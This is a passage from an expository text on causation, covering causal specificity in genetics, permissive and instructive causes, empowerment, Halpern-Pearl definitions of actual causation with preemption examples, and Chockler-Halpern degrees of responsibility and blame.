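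Specificity looks like a way to meet that demand. *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non-parity* points out that changing the DNA could produce any protein sequence of a given length. Changing the polymerase affects whether the cell makes a protein and how fast, but not the protein's sequence. DNA is like the radio's dial, and polymerase is like its switch. Bourrat notes that the radio example has the same formal structure as the transcription model used by Griffiths and colleagues.

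Splicing is harder to dismiss. The fruit fly gene DSCAM, which helps neurons recognise each other, contains alternative segments that a cell can join in 38,016 combinations, each giving a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues compared how much splicing and DNA contribute to the variety of products in three cases:

| Case | Splicing (bits) | DNA (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSCAM in the neurons of one fly | 15.2 | 0 |
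| Two related human genes, with three variants each | 1.6 | 1 |
| About 100 vertebrate cell adhesion genes, with about 150 variants each | 7.2 | 6.6 |

The first row gives DNA zero bits because the gene does not vary between the neurons in one fly. All the differences between their proteins come from splicing.

Critics have used such cases against Waters, accusing him of treating DNA as the only specific actual difference maker. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* replies that DNA was his main example, and that his criterion can apply to any kind of variable. By that criterion, splicing agents are also specific actual difference makers.

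### Which variation should count

Weber accepts the measure but objects to how Griffiths and colleagues applied it. They meant to use actual frequencies, but lacked the data and treated every splice variant as equally common. If instead one DSCAM variant made up 90% of the molecules and the others shared the remaining 10% equally, the figure for splicing would fall from 15.2 bits to about 2.

Weber argues that counting every physically possible variation doesn't work either, because it includes absurd cases. For example, splicing molecules that changed which signal they recognise after every cut could produce a vast range of proteins from one gene, which would make splicing look as specific as DNA. But no cell could acquire such molecules by any natural process.

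He proposes counting only biologically normal variation, meaning changes that natural processes could produce with a non-negligible probability and that would let the rest of the organism function normally. A mutation of one DNA letter qualifies, but the shape-shifting splicing molecules don't.

Griffiths and colleagues argued that the splicing machinery also evolves, so its normal variation must be larger than any existing population shows. Weber replies that splicing depends on short signals in the RNA that mark where to cut. If the machinery evolved to recognise different signals, the same RNA probably wouldn't contain them, and splicing would stop. So for a fixed gene, the existing variants are roughly all that splicing can produce.

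DNA has much more room to vary. A protein of 333 amino acids has $20^{333}$ possible sequences, or about 1,440 bits. Weber admits that nearly all of these will never exist, so he also considers just two substitutions, which could arise within a few generations:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{333\times 332}{2}\times 20^2\right)\approx 24.4\text{ bits}.$$

The fraction is the number of pairs of positions, and $20^2$ is the number of ways to fill each pair with amino acids. The result exceeds the 15.2 bits for splicing.

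That comparison depends on its assumptions. With one substitution instead of two, the same formula gives 12.7 bits, less than the figure for splicing. For a protein of about 2,000 amino acids, closer to the length of DSCAM's, one substitution gives 15.3 bits, almost the same as for splicing. Weber also weights all the double mutants equally, as Griffiths and colleagues did with splice variants. If one fly in a million had a double mutation in the gene, the actual variation would be less than 0.0001 bits.

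Weber can answer that he is measuring potential, so it doesn't matter how rare a mutation is. But then the result depends on the probability below which a mutation counts as negligible, and he doesn't specify one.

The two sides also seem to be explaining different things. Splicing explains why two neurons in the same fly make different versions of a protein, while DNA explains differences that pass from parent to offspring. Someone asking why a family has an inherited disease has good reason to look at the DNA first, but that reason depends on the question and doesn't give genes a privileged place in every explanation. The case against polymerase is stronger, because it has little control over the sequence on either timescale.

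### Instructive and permissive causes

Developmental biologists draw a related distinction between causes that instruct and causes that only permit. In the early twentieth century, Hans Spemann studied a region of the embryo that he called the organizer. It causes neighbouring tissue to develop into an organised body, with a nervous system and hundreds of cell types in the right places. The organizer's signal turned out to be simple, though many biologists had assumed that such an elaborate result needed elaborate instructions. The signal is a permissive cause because it switches on a process that the responding cells are already equipped to carry out.

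Woodward suggested that instructive causes are the more specific ones. This fits the organizer fairly well, since a signal that is either present or absent can provide at most 1 bit of information about the outcome, however complicated the outcome is. Bourrat's *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) develops the suggestion by combining range of control with the one-to-one measure. Instructive causes score higher than permissive causes on both.

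Calcott objects that DNA doesn't fit, because it has an enormous range but is far from one-to-one. He also rejects Bourrat's comparison of permissive causes with background conditions, such as the oxygen present when somebody strikes a match. The organizer's signal is more like the match because it triggers development, yet it is still only permissive.

In Calcott's account, a permissive cause works like a robust switch, in which many conditions lead to a few definite results. An instructive cause controls what the switch does. His model is a box with two slots at the top and four buckets at the bottom. A ball drops through one slot, and rows of pins guide it to a bucket. Choosing the slot is the permissive cause, and arranging the pins is the instructive one.

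In a simplified box where the ball never bounces at random, each of the two slots leads to one of four buckets, so there are $4\times 4 = 16$ possible rules connecting slots to buckets. Choosing the slot provides at most 1 bit. Choosing the rule takes 4 bits, but the bucket where one ball lands can reveal only 2 of them. A measure based only on the final outcome therefore misses half of what the pins determine.

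Unlike comparing two specificities, this explains where the complexity comes from when a simple signal has an elaborate result. It also extends the case for DNA beyond protein sequences to the control of when and where cells make proteins. However, Calcott concedes that biologists use the two terms loosely, so no single definition is likely to fit every use.

### Empowerment

Channel capacity can also measure how much influence an agent has available. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from its actions to its later sensor readings:

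$$\text{empowerment}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

Here $A$ is the action, or a sequence of actions, and $S'$ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The maximum runs over every way of choosing actions, so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent usually does.

A robot on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring tiles, and its sensor reports its position. In the middle of the room, its actions can produce five different readings, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. Over two steps in the middle of a large room, it can reach 13 tiles, which gives 3.70 bits. If its sensor is broken, its empowerment is zero, even if it can still move objects in the room.

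In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) stress that empowerment concerns possible control, which the agent may or may not use well.

In the thermostat example, suppose an actor takes over the heater and can feel afterwards whether the room is comfortable.

| What the actor knows | Cold on 90% of days | Cold on 50% of days |
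| --- | --- | --- |
| Can't see the weather | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Sees the weather | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If nine days in ten are cold and the actor can't see the weather, turning the heater on gives a 0.9 chance of comfort and turning it off gives 0.1. The two settings are equally reliable, so the capacity comes from using each half the time. Comfort is then as uncertain as a coin toss, and knowing the setting leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty:

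$$1-0.47=0.53\text{ bits}.$$

Information flow for the same heater was only 0.21 bits, because it kept the heater on 90% of the time.

If half the days are cold, the capacity is zero because, as before, either setting gives an even chance of comfort. An actor who sees the weather can make any room comfortable or uncomfortable, which is 1 bit of control in both climates. Seeing the weather therefore adds 1 bit in this climate and 0.47 bits in the other. In each case, the gain equals the entropy of the weather.

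### Influence that nobody uses

To use the full bit of capacity, the actor would have to make the room uncomfortable half the time. That might be useful for sending signals, but not for heating a home. A good thermostat keeps the room comfortable every day, so it uses none of the capacity.

A system can also have high capacity but no actual effect. Suppose an occupant can override a working thermostat and can see the weather, but never touches the override. The occupant's capacity is 1 bit, but removing the override would not change the outcome on any day.

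The organizer's signal has a large effect but low specificity. Without it, no organised body would form, yet its specificity is at most 1 bit. Other causes are highly specific but have little effect. A dial with sixteen settings that each change a room's temperature by a hundredth of a degree has a specificity of 4 bits if a thermometer can tell the settings apart, even though people in the room would not feel the difference. Mutual information, like relative entropy, does not measure how far apart the outcomes are.

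### How much information regulation needs

LuValle and colleagues ask whether a system must have some of this capacity to regulate anything. They prove that it must, for one simple task. A challenge takes one of two values with equal probability. A sensor registers it, a controller chooses an action, and the action produces a response that should match the challenge. If the response is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, which has to be less than one half, each link in the chain must carry at least

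$$1-h(\varepsilon)\text{ bits},$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\varepsilon$. The proof has two steps. A response that usually matches the challenge provides at least this much information about it, and a chain can't deliver more information than its weakest link carries. If half the days are cold and a heater matches the weather on 90% of them, every link from the weather to the heater must carry at least 0.53 bits.

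A controller can have enough information and still regulate badly. LuValle and colleagues compared two controllers that were identical except that one reversed every action. In both, the sensor and actuator each made errors 10% of the time and carried 0.53 bits of information, while the internal link made errors 5% of the time and carried 0.71 bits. The controller that reversed its actions succeeded 21.2% of the time, and the other 78.8%. The amounts of information were the same because reversing an action loses none.

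The requirement also disappears if the challenge is predictable or can reach the response by another route. If nine days in ten are cold, a household that leaves the heater on is comfortable 90% of the time without any information about the weather. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that a system needs informative links to do better than a fixed response on this task. LuValle and colleagues offer their framework as a step towards studying life and agency, but they say that neither the amount of information nor the complexity of a response is enough to establish either.

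## Actual causation when a backup would have produced the same outcome

Specificity and channel capacity describe what a cause can do in general. An actual cause is an event that did bring about a particular outcome. Comparing the world with and without that event can miss its causal role completely, as in the earlier example of the room with a second heater.

Suppose the second heater is a backup that starts only if the weather is cold and the main heater is off. Last Tuesday was cold, the main heater ran all day, and the backup never started.

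Lawyers call the with-and-without comparison the but-for test, because the question is whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. The test gives the right answer in most everyday cases but fails when something else could have produced the same outcome.

In equations, let $Z=1$ if it is cold, $X=1$ if the main heater is on, $B=1$ if the backup is on and $Y=1$ if the room is comfortable:

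$$X=Z,\qquad B=Z\land\neg X,\qquad Y=1\ \text{exactly when}\ (X\lor B)=Z.$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". On Tuesday, $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ were 1 and $B$ was 0. Forcing $X$ to 0 changes $B$ to 1 and leaves $Y$ at 1, so the main heater fails the test even though it produced all the heat.

### Preemption and overdetermination

The backup heater is a case of early preemption, in which the main cause stops the backup before it starts. In late preemption, the backup starts but arrives too late. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. In overdetermination, both causes run to completion. For example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would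 have burned the forest down.

The but-for test identifies no cause in any of these cases. Most people, however, would say that the main heater and Suzy's throw were causes but Billy's throw was not, and that the lightning and the match were both causes.

Describing the outcome in more detail solves the problem only in some cases. Without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, so that exact shattering depended on her. But the extra detail doesn't help if the backup heater would have warmed the room in exactly the same way. It would also make a breeze that slowed Suzy's rock by a millisecond count as a cause of the shattering.

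### Halpern's modified definition

The best-known definitions of actual causation come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest of the three versions. It applies to a structural causal model together with the actual background conditions. In that setting, $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

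- AC1: $X=x$ and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w^*$, and an alternative value $x'$, such that the outcome would not have happened under $do(X=x',\,W=w^*)$.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal. If $X$ consists of several variables, no smaller selection of them meets the first two conditions.

AC3 keeps out irrelevant additions. Without it, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.

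AC2 is a but-for test in which the analyst may hold any of the other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. If no variables are held fixed ($W$ is empty), AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

The backup heater was off on Tuesday, so the analyst may hold it off while also forcing the main heater off. The room is then unheated on a cold day and uncomfortable, so the main heater was an actual cause of Tuesday's comfort.

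The rocks need a more careful model. If the only variables are Suzy's throw $ST$, Billy's throw $BT$ and the shattering $BS$, with $BS=ST\lor BT$, then the two children are interchangeable and no definition could tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

$$SH=ST,\qquad BH=BT\land\neg SH,\qquad BS=SH\lor BH.$$

Both children threw, but only Suzy's rock hit the bottle ($SH=1$, $BH=0$). To test Suzy's throw, the analyst holds $BH$ at 0 and sets $ST$ to 0. Then $SH=0$ and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. To test Billy's throw, the analyst sets $BT$ to 0, and Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle. Billy's throw would matter only if $SH$ were 0, but the analyst can't hold it there because its actual value was 1, so his throw was not a cause.

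In the forest fire example, the fire doesn't depend on the lightning alone or the match alone, whichever other facts we hold fixed as they actually were. Removing both would prevent the fire, so the pair is a cause and each member is what Halpern calls part of a cause. If the wood had been so wet that the fire needed both, each would have been a but-for cause by itself.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) use a loan decision to defend freezing some variables and not others, which can seem like a trick for getting the right answer. An applicant's gender affects the decision through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks men and women are. Someone who considers salary a legitimate factor can hold perceived reliability at its actual value and see how gender affects the decision through salary alone. The natural direct effect of the contraceptive pill used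 the same method, as does holding the backup heater off to isolate the path from the main heater to the room.

### Earlier versions and Wright's test

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, from 2001, was more permissive because it let the analyst give other variables values they never had. It counted Suzy's throw as a cause because whether the bottle shatters depends on her throw if Billy doesn't throw. The same reasoning applies to Billy's throw, so the definition also required that the outcome still occur when the analyst kept the cause, made the imagined changes, and then returned any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. If Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, but Billy's rock is reset to not hitting, its actual value, the bottle stays whole.

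Mark Hopkins and Pearl then found a counterexample to the original definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Loading B's gun didn't kill the prisoner, since nobody fired it, but the original definition counts it as a cause because the death would depend on it if B shot and C didn't. The updated definition of 2005 requires the outcome to still occur even if the analyst makes only some of the imagined changes. If A loads the gun but neither B nor C shoots, the prisoner lives, so loading the gun is no longer a cause.

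The updated version still gives some odd results. If one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, only the winner's supporters are causes of the victory. But if a third candidate also runs and gets no votes, the loser's two supporters become causes too. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate instead, one of the loser's supporters could have created a tie by doing the same.

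The modified definition avoids these results because it forbids imagined values. It is also stricter overall. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both of the others. All three definitions agree about but-for causes.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, under which an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Lightning and dry wood are sufficient for a forest fire, and dry wood alone isn't, so the lightning was a cause. By the same reasoning, the match was also a cause. This suits courts, which don't want each of two arsonists to escape liability by pointing to the other's fire.

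Preemption makes the word "sufficient" in Wright's test harder to interpret. Billy's accurate throw seems sufficient to break the bottle. Excluding it requires the sufficient set to include the bottle being intact when his rock arrives, which it wasn't. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) presents formal models as a way to avoid such disputes over wording. However, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) constructs a formal definition based on Wright's test and gives conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions.

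### Matching equations, different verdicts

An engineer flips a railway switch, sending an approaching train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly when it would have anyway. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival.

Let $F=1$ if the engineer flips the switch, $L=1$ if the train takes the left track and $A=1$ if the train arrives. Then $L=\neg F$ and $A=F\lor L$. The equations for the backup heater on a cold day, $B=\neg X$ and $Y=X\lor B$, have the same form, and the actual values also match. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore classify the heater and the switch the same way. Both are causes under the modified definition. In the switch case, the train does not arrive if the analyst holds $L=0$ and sets $F=0$.

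Another awkward case involves an antidote. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, has put an antidote in it. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Few people think the antidote saved the victim, but it is a cause of survival under the original and updated definitions. Under the modified definition, it is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison, just as the match is part of a cause of the fire. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, but admits that intuitions may differ.

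The strictness of the modified definition causes problems in other cases. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, describe a gang leader who orders an obedient henchman to join him in shooting someone. Both shoot, and either shot would kill. The leader's action is a but-for cause, since the henchman shoots only if the leader does. The henchman's shot isn't a cause or even part of one, because the leader's shot would kill the victim anyway, and combining the two shots into one cause violates minimality. Even if the henchman were only *likely* to obey, the probability that his shot was a cause would still be zero. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable. The older definitions do count his shot as a cause, because they allow it to be tested in a scenario where the leader doesn't shoot.

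### Which variables the model includes

One response to such cases is to attribute the problem to the choice of model. If the train's route is a single variable, "left" or "right", holding other variables fixed can't make the train's arrival depend on the switch, so flipping the switch isn't a cause. Whether the main heater counts as a cause also depends on the model. If the model omits the variable for the backup, comfort on a cold day no longer depends on the main heater, whatever the analyst holds fixed.

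Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, argues that many supposed counterexamples fit two different stories, which can be distinguished by adding variables. In one example, three switches, each with three positions, control a lamp that is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Two switches match and the third is in a different position, so the third seems irrelevant. But the same equation describes a lamp that is on whenever some position is empty. In that story, the third switch matters because it isn't in the empty position. Under the modified definition, the third switch is a cause only if the model includes variables recording which positions are empty.

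The forest fire example shows how much freedom this gives the modeller. The modeller can add a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" and let the fire occur if there is lightning or if that variable is 1. The predictions about when the forest burns stay the same, but the lightning is now a full cause and the match isn't part of one, because the new variable makes the match a backup.

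Halpern considers it a strength that a verdict always depends on the model. He thinks people should argue about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do. This is persuasive in the rock-throwing example, where the added variables record a physical fact about whose rock hit. It is less persuasive in the fire example, because whether to single out fires started by the match alone depends on what the modeller is interested in, and an arsonist's lawyer would have a stake in that choice.

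### What counts as normal

Another response adds information about how normal a situation is, which the equations leave out. The counterfactual situation that shows an event to be a cause is called its witness. For the main heater, the witness is a cold day with both heaters off. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed counting a witness only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, where "normal" covers what is typical, what people expect and what moral or legal rules require.

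This explains why people don't blame a forest fire on oxygen, since a forest without oxygen is far less normal than one where a camper drops a match. It also handles the train example, because the witness there is also abnormal, with a train that fails to take the left track when the switch points left.

The normality condition also helps with the thermostat. Under the plain modified definition, cold weather on Tuesday was a cause of the comfortable room, because if the analyst holds the heater on and makes the day mild, the room is too hot. In Hitchcock's version of this puzzle, an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. Under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, even though it also led to the poisoning. In both cases, the normality condition excludes the witness because it breaks a rule of the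 story. The thermostat runs the heater on a mild day, or the assassin poisons the coffee without his reason for doing so.

Unfortunately, the same condition excludes the main heater as a cause. Its witness is a world where the backup fails to start when it should, which is also abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour raise this objection about Suzy, whose witness is a world where Billy, who is accurate, throws at an intact bottle and misses. In his book, Halpern concedes that Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself if this world is abnormal, but replies that it doesn't seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour think he says so only because the theory needs it.

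They follow him through several repairs:

- The first proposal also fails for a gardener who waters her plants, as she always does. Not watering them would be less normal, so the watering doesn't cause them to survive.
- Ranking the candidates by how normal their witnesses are fixes this, because a gardener who forgets is more normal than a sky without a sun. It still doesn't single out Suzy.
- Comparing the probabilities of whole sets of situations gets Suzy right only if Billy probably won't throw or is a poor shot, which spoils the example.
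- Counting the interventions needed to reach the witness penalises every fact that the analyst freezes, although freezing facts was the idea behind the modified definition.

Every version gets the rock-throwing case wrong, even though the plain definition gets it right, and this is a serious objection to these particular rules. People's judgements about causes probably do depend on what is normal, but nobody has yet turned that into a rule that fixes one case without getting another wrong.

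### Recent work

Most of this debate concerns how to ignore a backup. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) first gives a reason to ignore one. He argues that a causal model is usually just the simplest one that fits the experiments so far. The real system may allow results that nobody has seen, so it helps to know what would depend on what if the model had fewer arrows.

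His models are nondeterministic, meaning that an equation can allow several values. In the bottle example, he removes the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering, so Billy's throw no longer has any route to the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and otherwise may or may not. Without Suzy's throw it might have survived, so her throw was a cause. An arrow can be removed only if doing so leaves no other route from the variable it starts at to the variable it points to, destroys no dependence that held in the actual case, and adds as few new dependences as possible.

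Beckers notes that the arrow cutting of Janzing and colleagues is another way to carry out the same removal. His account gives a reason to ignore backups without relying on intuitions about examples. But that reason concerns learning and communicating a model, so it doesn't explain why a court that already knows exactly how both heaters work would still ask which one heated the room.

Halpern and Pass generalise the modified definition instead. In their version, $A$ caused $B$ if both are true and there is some true statement $C$ such that, if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true, $B$ would have been false. They also keep a minimality condition. For the heater, $C$ is "the backup was off". The definition requires only some account of counterfactuals, so it also covers backtracking, beliefs and causes of the form "one or other of these events". If the statements are limited to combinations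 of variables having particular values, it reduces to the modified definition.

The choice of $C$ must be restricted, however. Suppose a neighbour sneezed on Tuesday, and let $C$ be the true statement "the neighbour sneezed or the room was uncomfortable". If the neighbour had not sneezed and $C$ were still true, the room would have been uncomfortable, so the sneeze passes the test. Halpern and Pass define causation relative to a chosen language, and a careless choice of language would make almost anything count as a cause.

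The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions of actual causation, which they divide into competing families. Counterfactual definitions test whether the effect would have been absent if the cause had been. Regularity definitions, like Wright's, are based on a minimal set of actual conditions sufficient for the effect. "Factual" definitions test whether the effect follows from supposing that the cause occurred, without first assuming whether either event did. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proves that their latest factual definition agrees in every model with one of their regularity definitions and with a counterfactual definition he constructs. No example could therefore favour one of these three definitions over the others. The proof covers only these formal versions, so it doesn't show that the three ideas are the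 same in general.

Beckers also objects to how they separate preemption from switches. In their recent definitions, an analyst may set aside a background fact only if it is more deviant than its absence. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor's murderous intention is deviant, so the analyst can ignore it and conclude that the trainee's shot caused the death. Beckers then changes the story so that the victim reaches the hospital alive, and a trainee surgeon saves him while a senior surgeon stands ready to take over. The equations are identical, but a surgeon's readiness to help isn't deviant, so the analyst can't ignore it. The definitions then imply that the trainee's operation didn't cause the patient to survive, which is hard to accept.

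Actual causation is also hard to compute. Checking whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Checking under the original definition is even harder. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for a suitable set of frozen variables with an average over many such sets, which a computer can estimate by random sampling.

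In one example, a bank checks the credit of men and rejects all other applicants outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is turned down. Changing only her gender wouldn't have helped, since a man with her credit would have failed the check, and neither would changing only her credit. But she never failed a check. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and changes her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender, not her credit, was the cause. The new score, called probabilistic causal impact, combines how far the outcome persists when the candidate cause stays the same with how far the outcome changes when the candidate cause changes. The score ranks Alice's credit above her gender when no variables are held fixed, and her gender above her credit when they are.

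Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In their tests, each limited to an hour, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Sampling worked up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and it identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables. Sampling can miss a cause that only a few sets reveal, and in the worst case it takes at least as much computation as exact search.

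The score also depends on how the analyst weights the sets. For the main heater on a cold day, the part that measures change equals the weight given to sets that freeze the backup, so it is 0.5 if they get half the weight and 0.9 if they get nine-tenths. Urbaniak and colleagues see the weights as a way to discount flukes. For example, someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump seems more responsible for the fire than someone whose match lands on a squirrel that then runs to the pump. Discounting flukes is reasonable, but a score of 0.9 means little to a reader who hasn't seen the weights.

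### Is agreement with intuition the right test?

The table compares common verdicts with those of the three Halpern-Pearl definitions, leaving normality aside.

| Candidate cause | Common verdict | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main heater, with the backup off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy's throw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's throw | No | No | No |
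| Match, when lightning was also enough | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | No | Original yes, updated no | No |
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee | No | Yes | Part of a cause |
| Switch, with a variable for each track | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shot by the obedient henchman | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the definitions matches every common verdict, and no rule that uses only equations and actual values could do so if the heater and the switch are modeled as they are here. A definition could match them all by adding enough information about norms, but the attempts so far get some cases wrong that the simpler definitions got right.

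It isn't obvious that a definition should match every intuition about these cases. Intuitions deserve some weight, because "cause" is an ordinary word that juries have to apply, and a definition under which Suzy's throw wasn't a cause would not capture what people mean by it. But people disagree about several of the cases, and Beckers points out that Andreas and Günther changed their minds about what distinguishes preemption from a switch while still using such cases as evidence. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove his definition right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

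How useful a causal verdict is depends on what it is for. Rosenberg and Glymour observe that the verdict they find intolerable for the henchman is correct for a machine. If one component is stuck on, and it switches on a second component that also produces the fault, the repair is to replace the first. The same equations describe the gang, but a jury needs to know who killed someone rather than what to fix. The but-for test correctly shows that the household with two heaters can send the main one away for repair without getting cold, but the household needs the actual cause to work out which heater burned Tuesday's fuel.

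## Degrees of responsibility when many causes act together

Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, everyone who votes for the winner of an election is a cause of the victory, whether the result is 6–5 or 11–0. Yet the two cases seem different, because only in the 6–5 election could one of the winner's voters have changed the result by switching. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number that captures this difference.

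### Counting the changes

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. If the event wasn't a cause at all, the degree is 0.

In a 6–5 win, the result depends on each of the winner's six supporters, so $k=0$ and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 win, five other supporters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more switch could change the winner, so $k=5$ and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. In a 1,001–0 win, the degree falls to 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

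Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to assess a system's fault tolerance. A component with a degree of responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure. If any one of three components would be enough, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system survives the loss of any two. The measure detects redundancy that cutting one arrow at a time misses. In the error-correcting code with three copies of a bit, each copy's arrow has zero strength by itself, but each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because changing one of the other copies would make that copy decisive.

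Halpern's modified definition doesn't allow other variables to be set to imagined values, so responsibility has to be calculated differently. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses $1/k$, where $k$ is now the smallest possible total of the events that make up the cause and the variables the analyst holds fixed. In the 11–0 vote, six supporters must switch to change the winner, so any six together are a cause and each has a degree of 1/6, as before. In the 6–5 vote, each supporter alone is a cause and has a degree of 1.

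The two versions give the main heater different degrees of responsibility on the cold day when the backup stayed off. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives it a degree of 1, because the backup was already off and holding it off isn't a change. The later version counts the backup because it is held fixed, so the degree is 1/2. The lower figure seems better if the degree is supposed to reflect redundancy, since a backup was ready to start. Chockler and Halpern can also get 1/2 for Suzy's throw by ruling out situations in which Billy throws accurately and still misses.

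### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect, given what the agent believed before acting:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_s P(s)\times(\text{responsibility in situation } s).$$

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

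The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs go into the formula. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it kills people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed. The family's lawyer will argue that the doctor should have known, and the degree of blame is high given what a doctor who had checked would believe. The formula works with either set of beliefs but doesn't specify which to use.

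Blame can also depend on beliefs after the event. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour \$300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of the spraying to the neighbour is \$30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a 1/3 chance that it wouldn't have happened without the spraying. The farmer's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of \$100. Here the degree of blame equals the probability of necessity, because the farmer's responsibility in each possible situation is either 0 or 1.

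Blame can also cover agents who turn out not to be causes. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms of waste and the other with 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, the smaller polluter isn't a cause under the modified definition, because the larger one's waste was enough without it. But if the smaller company had thought there was an even chance that the larger one would dump only 40 kilograms, its degree of blame would be 0.5, because its own 60 would have been decisive in that case.

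Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so neither number is a moral verdict. American law also sometimes rejects such fractions. If two rocks hit a \$100 bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But if one thrower has no money, the owner can recover the full \$100 from the other.

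### Problems with the count

Degrees of responsibility aren't shares of an outcome, and they needn't add up to 1. The table shows this for eleven voters.

| Result | Degree of each winning voter | Sum of the degrees | Equal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/7 |
| 9–2 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1/9 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |

The sum of the degrees is largest in the closest election, where the result depends on each of six voters individually. The degrees add up to 1 in some cases. For example, if a plan needs $n$ tasks and the team completes none of them, each missed task has a degree of $1/n$. In general, though, the degrees don't add up to 1, so they can't be used as shares of a total.

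The formula also does not account for how likely each change was. When lightning and a match both start a forest fire, the match's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whether lightning strikes there every hot afternoon or once a century. In the 11–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/6 whether the five others who would have to switch were undecided until the last minute or were lifelong members of the winner's party.

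Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and considers several alternatives. One halves the degree for each change needed, which would reduce it to 1/32 in the 11–0 vote. This makes the degree fall faster but still treats all changes as equally likely.

Another problem is that the result depends on who counts as a single agent. Suppose the winner gets all eleven votes, but one person controls eight of them and another controls three:

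| Who casts the eleven votes | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- |
| Eleven separate voters | 1/6 each |
| Blocks of 8 and 3 that can't split | 1 for the larger, 0 for the smaller |
| Blocks of 8 and 3 that can split | 1 for the larger, 1/2 for the smaller |
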